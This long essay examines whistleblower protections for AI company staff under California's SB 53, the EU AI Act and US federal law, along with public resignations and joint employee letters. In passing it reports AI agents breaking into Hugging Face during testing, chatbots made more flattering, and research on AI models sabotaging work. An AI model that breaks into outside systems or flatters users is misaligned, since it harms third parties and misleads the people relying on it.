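If the company offers its model in Europe, the researcher can also write to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The office opened a reporting tool in late November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. This is a much wider group than SB 53 protects.

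The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says that people can attach documents, write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. Someone with no professional connection to the company they are reporting would have to use the separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, whose page says that complainants must identify themselves and give contact details.

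Her report has to allege a breach of the AI Act. The Act's obligations for models that the EU classes as posing systemic risks include assessing and reducing those risks, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. She could argue that the company failed to reduce a risk that its own test had found. If another team did add a safeguard, the AI Office would need to judge whether it was good enough.

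The Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened months before legal protection was due to begin. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting were not yet legally protected against retaliation. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 such reports would come under the Whistleblower Directive, which requires EU countries to protect people who report breaches of EU law.

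A directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee in Dublin or Paris would have a much clearer claim than the researcher in California, although both could use the same tool. Anonymity may be the most useful protection the EU offers the researcher.

### Securities law

To use US securities law, the researcher needs to connect the failed test to investors. A company may break securities law if it tells investors that it never releases models that fail its safety tests and then releases one, but a dangerous release alone is not a violation. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees can seek protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, when a publicly traded or SEC-registered company violates securities laws in deploying or marketing its technology.

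The SEC's Rule 21F-17 also prohibits agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency. Imposing such an agreement breaks the rule even if it never silences anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements concerned this kind of restriction, not the safety of a model.

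The SEC can pay people, including outsiders, for useful information. The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money the suit recovers, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The researcher might have such a case if her company had sold the model to a federal agency and falsely stated that the model had passed the test.

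A whistleblower can lose a case over the wording of these laws before anyone examines the danger they reported. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow readings by the Labor Department led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

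### When a danger breaks no law

The researcher's case is strong mainly because, as far as she knows, her company broke a written promise. If its framework instead let the chief executive release the model after a failed test, and its public summary reported the failure accurately, the model would be just as dangerous, but she might have no violation to report. In California she could still report a catastrophic danger, but the EU and securities routes would be much harder to use.

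The main gap in the law concerns dangers that are not illegal. In their 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, quoted by the research institute LawAI, AI company employees explained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated." US federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" that breaks no law, but only if they work for the government.

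Sayidali and colleagues apply this to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body. SB 53 might have helped a safety employee who foresaw a catastrophe, but probably not one who foresaw only a serious break-in.

SB 53's threshold also leaves out dangers that harm people one at a time. A chatbot could contribute to many separate deaths without any single incident involving more than 50 people. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups discussed the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide. They wrote that OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, but that no employee would have been legally protected if they reported such concerns outside the company.

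A lower threshold would have drawbacks, because almost any powerful technology poses some danger and companies need to know which disclosures they cannot punish. But courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades and have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The phrase would also exclude a vague worry that AI may turn out badly.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend that standard to people who work for private AI companies. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could take a retaliation claim to the Labor Department, and then to a federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. An employee who won could get their job back,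 with double back pay and damages. Employers could not use a non-disclosure agreement or compulsory private arbitration to defeat the claim.

The bill would help the researcher in the harder version of her case, in which the company broke no promise. But its definition of a violation includes a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger version of the bill, recommend deleting that phrase because, they warn, even a cosmetic response could give an employer a defence. Her company could point to the last-minute safeguard, and she would have to show both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguard was inadequate.

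The bill would also do little for someone who is still deciding whether to speak. It would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against a person who had made a protected report but, unlike the SEC's rule, would not penalise the company for imposing the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a report by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

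The bill has two other gaps that matter especially in AI. It leaves unclear whether taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation, although Daniel Kokotajlo faced this threat at OpenAI. It also leaves out many outside testers. If an independent evaluator had found the same failure, its staff might not have been protected, because they do not work for the company that built the model.

The bill has support from both parties but is not law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, whose chairman soon received a letter of support from 22 groups (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as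 an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version of that bill stalled in July, when a motion to begin debate failed 50–46 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but a single senator can block it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

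The House of Representatives has been working on broader legislation that could weaken California's law. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They later split it into 11 bills. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that one of the House bills, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Obernolte said in September that the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

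Congress can override SB 53. If it replaces state safety rules without passing whistleblower protections at least as strong, employees could lose some of the protection they already have. A federal law that included Grassley's protections would protect many people whom California's law does not cover, such as contractors and former staff.

### Why a forecast posted online is a weaker legal case

None of these laws would cover Jacob Coxon's resignation post well. He wrote to the public, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public disclosures. The post also named no specific breach, so an official who received it could not investigate a particular model and ask the company for the test results.

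The researcher reports a specific model, test, threshold and release date to someone with the power to investigate. Even if another team had already fixed the problem, SB 53 can still protect her, because it requires her to have reasonable cause for her belief, not to be right.

Posting the test logs online would put the researcher at much greater legal risk than posting an opinion. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when official reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. Without such a provision, the researcher has no clear protection under the bill if regulators ignore her and she turns to the press.

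### Confidential and public warnings compared

A confidential report can contain much more detail than a public one. The researcher can give California's Attorney General her logs and the manager's message, and SB 53 exempts her report from the state's public records law. A newspaper story might contain only a sentence about a failed test, omitting the model's weaknesses so that nobody can exploit them.

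Officials can also check what she tells them more easily than a journalist can. They can compare her logs with the company's published summary, and a company that blacks out parts of its safety documents must keep the full text for five years. A journalist can look for a second source but cannot compel the company to answer. Officials do not always get full answers either, as California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

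Publicity can bring results much faster than a report to the Attorney General. OpenAI began to retreat from its exit agreements within a day of the Vox investigation, whereas SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to act on an employee's report. If the report concerns a model already in public use, people remain exposed to the risk during a slow investigation. A willing manager could act faster than either route allows.

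Almost no one beyond the recipient sees a confidential report. The Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Other companies may never learn that a competitor found the same problem, and voters who haven't heard about a danger cannot press for action on it.

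No report under SB 53 or through the EU tool appears to have produced a publicly known result. The Commission's page on the tool gives no usage figures. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the employee reports the office has reviewed. This may give the first indication of whether anyone is using SB 53. The SEC has announced no outcome from the 2024 complaint about OpenAI.

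Confidential reporting may be working even though no results are known. If the researcher's report led her company to withdraw the model quietly, outsiders would probably never hear about it. Internal warnings are more likely to become public when managers do not act on them, as happened with Alex Turner's proposals at Google DeepMind. The lack of known results could also mean that hardly anyone has used the new channels.

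## What did people who resigned publicly before September 2026 say?

Before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, the best-known people to resign publicly from frontier AI companies were Geoffrey Hinton at Google, Jan Leike and Zoë Hitzig at OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic. Their complaints had little in common. Hinton feared the technology but praised his employer. Leike criticized his employer's priorities, and Hitzig objected to one product decision. Sharma described an unease that readers could not connect to anything specific.

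### Geoffrey Hinton and Jan Leike

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and explained why in an interview with the New York Times. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for research on neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports his fears that "bad actors" would misuse AI, that fake text and images would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, and that AI would take over more than drudge work. He thought companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

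Hinton relied on his own expertise and offered no documents or inside account. He had told CBS in March that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less.

He also avoided accusing Google of wrongdoing. In a tweet quoted by the Boston television station WHDH, he said he had left so he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, thanked him for a decade of contributions and said the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

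Leike criticised OpenAI directly in a thread on X explaining his resignation, which he posted on 17 May 2024, the day Vox exposed the company's exit agreements. He had been OpenAI's head of alignment and had co-led its Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike's main charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point".

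His evidence came from running the team, which he described as "sailing against the wind", according to Business Insider. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This was his most specific claim, but only someone who knew how OpenAI divided up its chips could check it.

Sam Altman did not dispute any of Leike's complaints. Inquirer's *Ex-OpenAI leader* quoted his reply that he was "super appreciative" of Leike's work and that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do". Altman agreed only in general terms and did not say which complaints he accepted. On the day of Leike's thread, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research.

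### Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham

Many of Leike's colleagues left more quietly. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AI's long-term risks had left within several months. He described them as "individually giving up", which is closer to what Albert Hirschman called exit than to organised protest.

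Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do the most economically valuable work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage called his role essentially his dream job, but said he wanted more freedom to publish, more independence, and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He also revealed that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). This was new and anyone could later confirm it, but he presented it as information about his departure and did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

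Limits on publishing also troubled Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025. He made no public announcement, but he told colleagues in a farewell message that the economic research team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. People who knew about the message described it to the magazine WIRED. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarised WIRED's story, including the sources' statement that at least one other team member had also left.

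Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied with his own internal memo. He argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution and should build solutions as well as point out problems. This does not quite answer Cunningham, who had not objected to solutions. It suggests that Kwon thought the company could reasonably consider its wider role when choosing research topics. Outsiders would struggle to judge the dispute because they cannot tell how many economic papers OpenAI has held back.

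Cunningham's choice of channel also meant he lost control of how his words were reported. Frank Landymore of the technology site Futurism later reported that Cunningham had accused OpenAI of turning his team into a "propaganda arm", a harsher phrase than the one WIRED's sources had passed on. Someone who publishes a letter can at least point critics to the full text.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

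On 9 February 2026, Sharma posted on X the letter he had shared with colleagues, but readers found it hard to say what it alleged. He had worked at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research team since the company formed it in early 2025. His research covered defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and the causes of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" became the headline, though he did not mean only AI. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quoted the next sentence, in which Sharma attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises". He came closest to criticizing Anthropic when he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". A longer extract in The Decoder shows that he had seen this in himself and in society as well as in the company,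 where he said staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

Sharma did not say what the pressures were, who applied them, or what anyone had set aside, so there was no specific claim about Anthropic's conduct for the company to confirm or deny. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The clarification concerned only his job, and it was fair because some headlines had overstated his role.

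Sharma's letter had four footnotes and ended with a poem, and he said he hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked it. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) was more sympathetic, calling it a moral resignation rather than a whistleblower's document because Sharma lamented without making accusations. It also argued that people had treated his letter and an unrelated Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models as one story.

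Sharma wrote the letter for his colleagues, who may have known which pressures he meant, and this may explain some of its vagueness. His duty of confidentiality could also have stopped him from describing them to anyone else. But an outsider who believed he was sincere would still not have known what Anthropic should do differently.

### Zoë Hitzig's essay

Hitzig left OpenAI on the day Sharma posted his letter, which was also the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years at the company working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models. She, Cunningham and others wrote *How People use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study, so she knew from her work what people use the chatbot for.

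Her essay appeared in the New York Times on 11 February under the title "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." The fullest summary is in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She did not object to advertising itself, because AI models are expensive to run and someone has to pay. She worried that advertisers might benefit from what users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. Users had shared these things partly because they thought they were talking to something with "no ulterior agenda". Advertising built on those conversations could manipulate people in ways that, she wrote, "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

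She cited Facebook as evidence. It had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but later weakened those promises. She also cited the Federal Trade Commission's findings about Facebook's privacy practices. She expected the first ads in ChatGPT to follow OpenAI's stated principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

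Scripps News also quoted her view that OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement, the time and attention people give a product. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* connects this with her claim that the company was making the chatbot more flattering. OpenAI has said that it does not design ChatGPT to maximise engagement. The Hans India's *Former OpenAI Researcher Warns Against Ads in ChatGPT, Citing Deep User Trust* notes that she did not accuse the company of breaking its promise to keep conversations private from advertisers.

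Unlike Sharma, Hitzig proposed remedies. She suggested that OpenAI could charge business customers more to fund free access, submit to independent oversight with real power over how it uses data, or hand control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

OpenAI seems never to have replied to Hitzig directly, and neither CNN nor Scripps News got a response in time for publication. The nearest thing to a reply came days before her essay, when Altman responded to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials making fun of ads in chatbots. He called the commercials deceptive and said that advertising lets OpenAI serve people who cannot afford a subscription, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Hitzig addressed that argument in her essay, calling it a false choice to offer poorer people either ads or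 nothing.

### What readers could check

Anyone could compare Hitzig's essay with OpenAI's announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it would match ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads, so Hitzig was right that the advertising system could draw on the archive of conversations. OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would see only totals such as views and clicks, and that users could turn personalisation off.

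OpenAI barred ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics, which partly addressed her concern about medical fears. But the company did not say whether an earlier conversation about an illness could influence a later ad next to a recipe.

The evidence on her forecast is mixed so far. OpenAI's advertising business has grown. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, reported that it passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days and reached 31 European countries in late August. In October OpenAI announced a US test of visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture, but it was still promising that advertising did not affect the chatbot's answers.

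OpenAI appears to have become more cautious about which data it uses to choose ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported at the end of August that the company was choosing ads based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. If this applies everywhere, OpenAI now uses less of the archive than it did when Hitzig resigned. It is harder to say whether the new visual ads are also more cautious. Before placing one, OpenAI's system judges whether the conversation is emotionally vulnerable. This protects users from badly timed advertising, but it also means that part of the advertising system assesses their emotional state.

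Better evidence may come from January 2027, when EU law will require OpenAI to publish a database of its ads, including who paid for each one, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people saw it. The database will not show whether ChatGPT has become more flattering or habit-forming, which is the harder of Hitzig's claims to test.

Readers could check what Hitzig said, but they had no similar way to check Sharma's letter. His seniority gave people a reason to worry, but he might have been describing either a serious failure at Anthropic or the ordinary compromises of working at a fast-growing company, and readers couldn't use later events to determine which.

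Caitlin Kalinowski and Alex Turner resigned later in 2026, after their companies made agreements with the Pentagon. They also objected to decisions that nobody denied.

### Departures that the press attributed to safety

Journalists often reported Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations together with others that had less to do with safety or had no known cause. xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within about a day of each other that week, which meant that half of the company's founding team had left. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks.

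Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells. Ba predicted that 2026 would be the "most consequential" year yet for the human species, which does not seem to be a complaint about xAI. Elon Musk said that he had reorganised the company to help it grow faster, which had "required parting ways with some people". Yet Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) presented the xAI exits as part of a conflict between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue. Tech Brew (2026) likewise saw "a bigger ethical problem" in the week's departures.

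Neither man cited safety as a reason for leaving, though it could have been one. xAI was facing a worldwide backlash because Grok had produced sexual images of women and children without their consent, and a founder who was unhappy about this might still have left politely. The forthcoming merger with Musk's company SpaceX might also have given them other reasons to leave.

CNN's account of the same week also included Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Of the people whose February departures CNN described, only Hitzig had clearly resigned over a decision she identified.

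Reporters had treated Sutskever's 2024 departure from OpenAI similarly. He had been on the board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023, so many people assumed he was leaving over safety, especially when Leike followed within days. In his only public explanation, Sutskever wrote that he trusted OpenAI to build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have been holding back criticism, which former staff at the time had financial reasons to do.

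Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026 after almost nine years. He was its chief futurist and had earlier led its mission alignment team, which the company dissolved in February. He gave colleagues no single reason for leaving. AInauten wrote in *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) that one departure does not prove a crisis, but called the pattern "hard to ignore".

A list of departures cannot show how many people objected to the company's conduct, so counting every departure as a warning overestimates how many insiders have given one. The departures may well still form a pattern, and a company that keeps losing safety staff loses their expertise whatever their reasons for leaving.

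### What leaving gains and loses

Most of these people gave up some influence in return for the freedom to speak. Hinton said this most plainly. He had no quarrel with Google but did not want to weigh each public remark against its interests. Brundage wanted to publish more freely. Hitzig could hardly have kept advising her employer on prices after calling it the next Facebook in a national newspaper.

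A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but Hirschman noticed that some organisations produce harms that reach everyone, including members who leave. For those members, leaving makes sense mainly as a way to fight the organisation from outside. A researcher who thinks that AI could kill everyone is in this position, because resigning from OpenAI does not protect anyone from what OpenAI builds.

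The same reasoning can keep people inside for too long. Hirschman observed that members of a harmful organisation may tell themselves that they have to stay to prevent something worse. This reason seems stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous, so someone who accepts it may never leave. He also argued that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the organisation's most forceful critics. At an AI company, a safety team may keep postponing its protest, or it may leave together and be replaced by people who worry less.

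The influence that people lost by resigning is hard to measure. OpenAI dissolved Leike's and Brundage's teams at about the time each man left, and their exits may have made those decisions easier. However, Leike had already reached his breaking point after a long disagreement, so he may have given up a senior title but very little power. People who resigned more clearly lost access to information. Hitzig could describe OpenAI's thinking about ads up to February 2026, but she has had to rely largely on the company's public announcements to follow later changes.

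Some people value that inside knowledge enough to join an AI company. A researcher who left the evaluator METR for OpenAI wanted to tell the world whether AI was about to start rapidly improving itself, and thought this would be easier to work out from inside a frontier company. The researcher also believed that the average research engineer would have more impact at METR, so whether someone has more influence inside or outside a company seems to depend on the job.

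In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied American public officials who had resigned in protest during the twentieth century and found that only 3% ever regained a position as good as the one they had left. They attributed this to an ethic of "team play", which made open dissent so risky that officials seldom tried it.

AI researchers have done much better. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. METR's *Tom Cunningham* profile lists him as a member of its technical staff who studies AI capabilities. An official who breaks with the US government cannot take the same job at a rival government, but an AI researcher can choose among several competing companies and a growing number of non-profits. Having these options makes it easier to speak out, but a resignation is weaker evidence of sincerity if the person could replace the job within a month.

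Some employees who stay also speak out. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The choice between keeping access and speaking freely therefore depends partly on how much criticism an employer will tolerate.

### Are resignation letters advertisements?

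By 2026, public resignations from AI companies had become so common that journalists were tired of them. Landymore complained that many were "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a start-up they were about to launch or join. He thought anyone who dropped enough dark hints had a good chance of making headlines.

This criticism has some merit. Leike's criticism of OpenAI was also, in effect, a recommendation of Anthropic, the competitor he joined soon afterwards, because Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company. Brundage put his next project in the title of his post. Vague letters are especially open to suspicion, because their writers get attention without making a specific claim that could be proved wrong.

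But a person's next job is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous and someone using the issue to promote a new venture would both probably go on to work on the problem. The theory also doesn't fit all the cases. Cunningham addressed his criticism to colleagues, and it reached the public only through other people. Sharma left to study poetry, and Landymore himself admitted that any angle Sharma had did not seem to have much to do with the AI industry.

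The charge of self-exoneration also fits Hinton and Sharma poorly. Sharma wrote that he had seen himself fail to live by his values. Hinton told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

Even a self-interested author can be right. If Hitzig had been planning to launch a rival chatbot without ads, readers would have had good reason to distrust her predictions about OpenAI, but they could still have read in the company's announcement that it used past chats to choose ads.

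## Do joint letters and statements by current staff carry more weight than one resignation?

A company can treat a resignation letter as one person's opinion, but this is harder when a thousand people sign the same text or when colleagues who stayed say the person who left was right. Staff of frontier AI companies have published two large joint warnings, in June 2024 and July 2026. Others have spoken up under their own names while still employed, or talked to journalists anonymously.

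### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only one of the five current employees to sign by name. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, so they evidently still worried about retaliation after leaving.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies properly, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They did not accuse any company of a particular breach.

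The signatories asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for staff to be allowed to raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stay protected. Their fourth and most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it first.

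The New York Times and the Associated Press both covered the letter the day it was released, so reporters had probably seen it in advance. The Times story was about "OpenAI insiders", and the AP described Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler as co-organisers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter. AIWI quotes Russell calling it brave and effective, "particularly as it's coming from the inside".

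OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google did not answer requests for comment. Ziegler told CNN that outsiders would still find it hard to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments.

The letter deserves limited credit for what companies did next. OpenAI and Anthropic had already moved to drop their non-disparagement clauses before it appeared. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, but said it had long had one. AIWI's account of the aftermath mentions no company that has accepted the fourth request, the only one that would protect an employee who gave confidential evidence to the public.

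### Who signed the July 2026 letter?

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had about a hundred times as many signatories and made no requests of the companies. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

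Press reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the total on the first day. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). In September, Fortune published "more than 1,100" in one article and "more than 1,300" in another. Both are true, but the second is closer to the full number.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the evening of the launch (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In that copy, 867 people signed by name and 267 anonymously. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Most of the rest came from smaller companies.

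At least twelve of the signatories, only about 1% of the list, were co-founders, chief officers or vice-presidents of those four companies. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Some other signatories are more senior than their job titles suggest. Nicholas Joseph is listed as a "Member of Technical Staff", but he wrote in his comment that he leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind its chatbot Claude.

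Most employees did not sign the letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites Andrew Trask's rough estimates, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, never heard about the letter, or disliked petitions. A letter also gives opponents no way to record their disagreement, so it cannot show what a typical employee thinks. thezvi points out that the share who signed was clearly much higher than 4% among the industry's best-known researchers.

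### What did the signatories agree on?

The signatories agreed on less than the headlines suggested. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) called the language "slightly vague" and noted that it did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

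The organisers' wording allowed people to sign for very different reasons, as 70 signatories' comments from the first day show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving more effort into safety, not doing research less quickly. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the letter but asked for "much more clarity" about what pacing meant.

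Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, criticised the letter clause by clause for "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either test models that break into other companies or machines that replace humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed on his blog, thezvi, that the phrase was ambiguous "on purpose", but defended it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. The much larger group of 2026 did not mention human extinction, which the thirteen signatories of 2024 had named as a possible outcome.

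The comments are often more informative than the letter because they show what a particular person has seen or believes, which a signature alone does not. Joseph wrote that Anthropic's models take over more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was adding to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. An anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies over whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or four.

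### Is it still dissent if the executives sign?

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who signed were therefore supporting something close to their employer's official position.

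For that reason it is hard to call the July letter dissent. In February 2026, by contrast, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Those employees wanted their companies to turn down a powerful customer, whereas the July signatories asked a government to do something their companies also wanted.

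Under Near and Miceli's definition, an executive who could stop a practice on their own would not be a whistleblower. Amodei can slow Anthropic down, but he has no power over OpenAI or companies in China, and the letter is about that problem. Coming from him, it is a request for regulation. A sceptic might add that the leading companies could gain from rules that bind their competitors. At least one signatory, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, shared this worry. He called his endorsement "conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

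Executives also risk very little by signing. In early September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan reported that OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. Pachocki may sincerely believe that his company cannot stop alone, but delaying that model would have been stronger evidence of his concern than signing a letter, because it would have required a much greater sacrifice.

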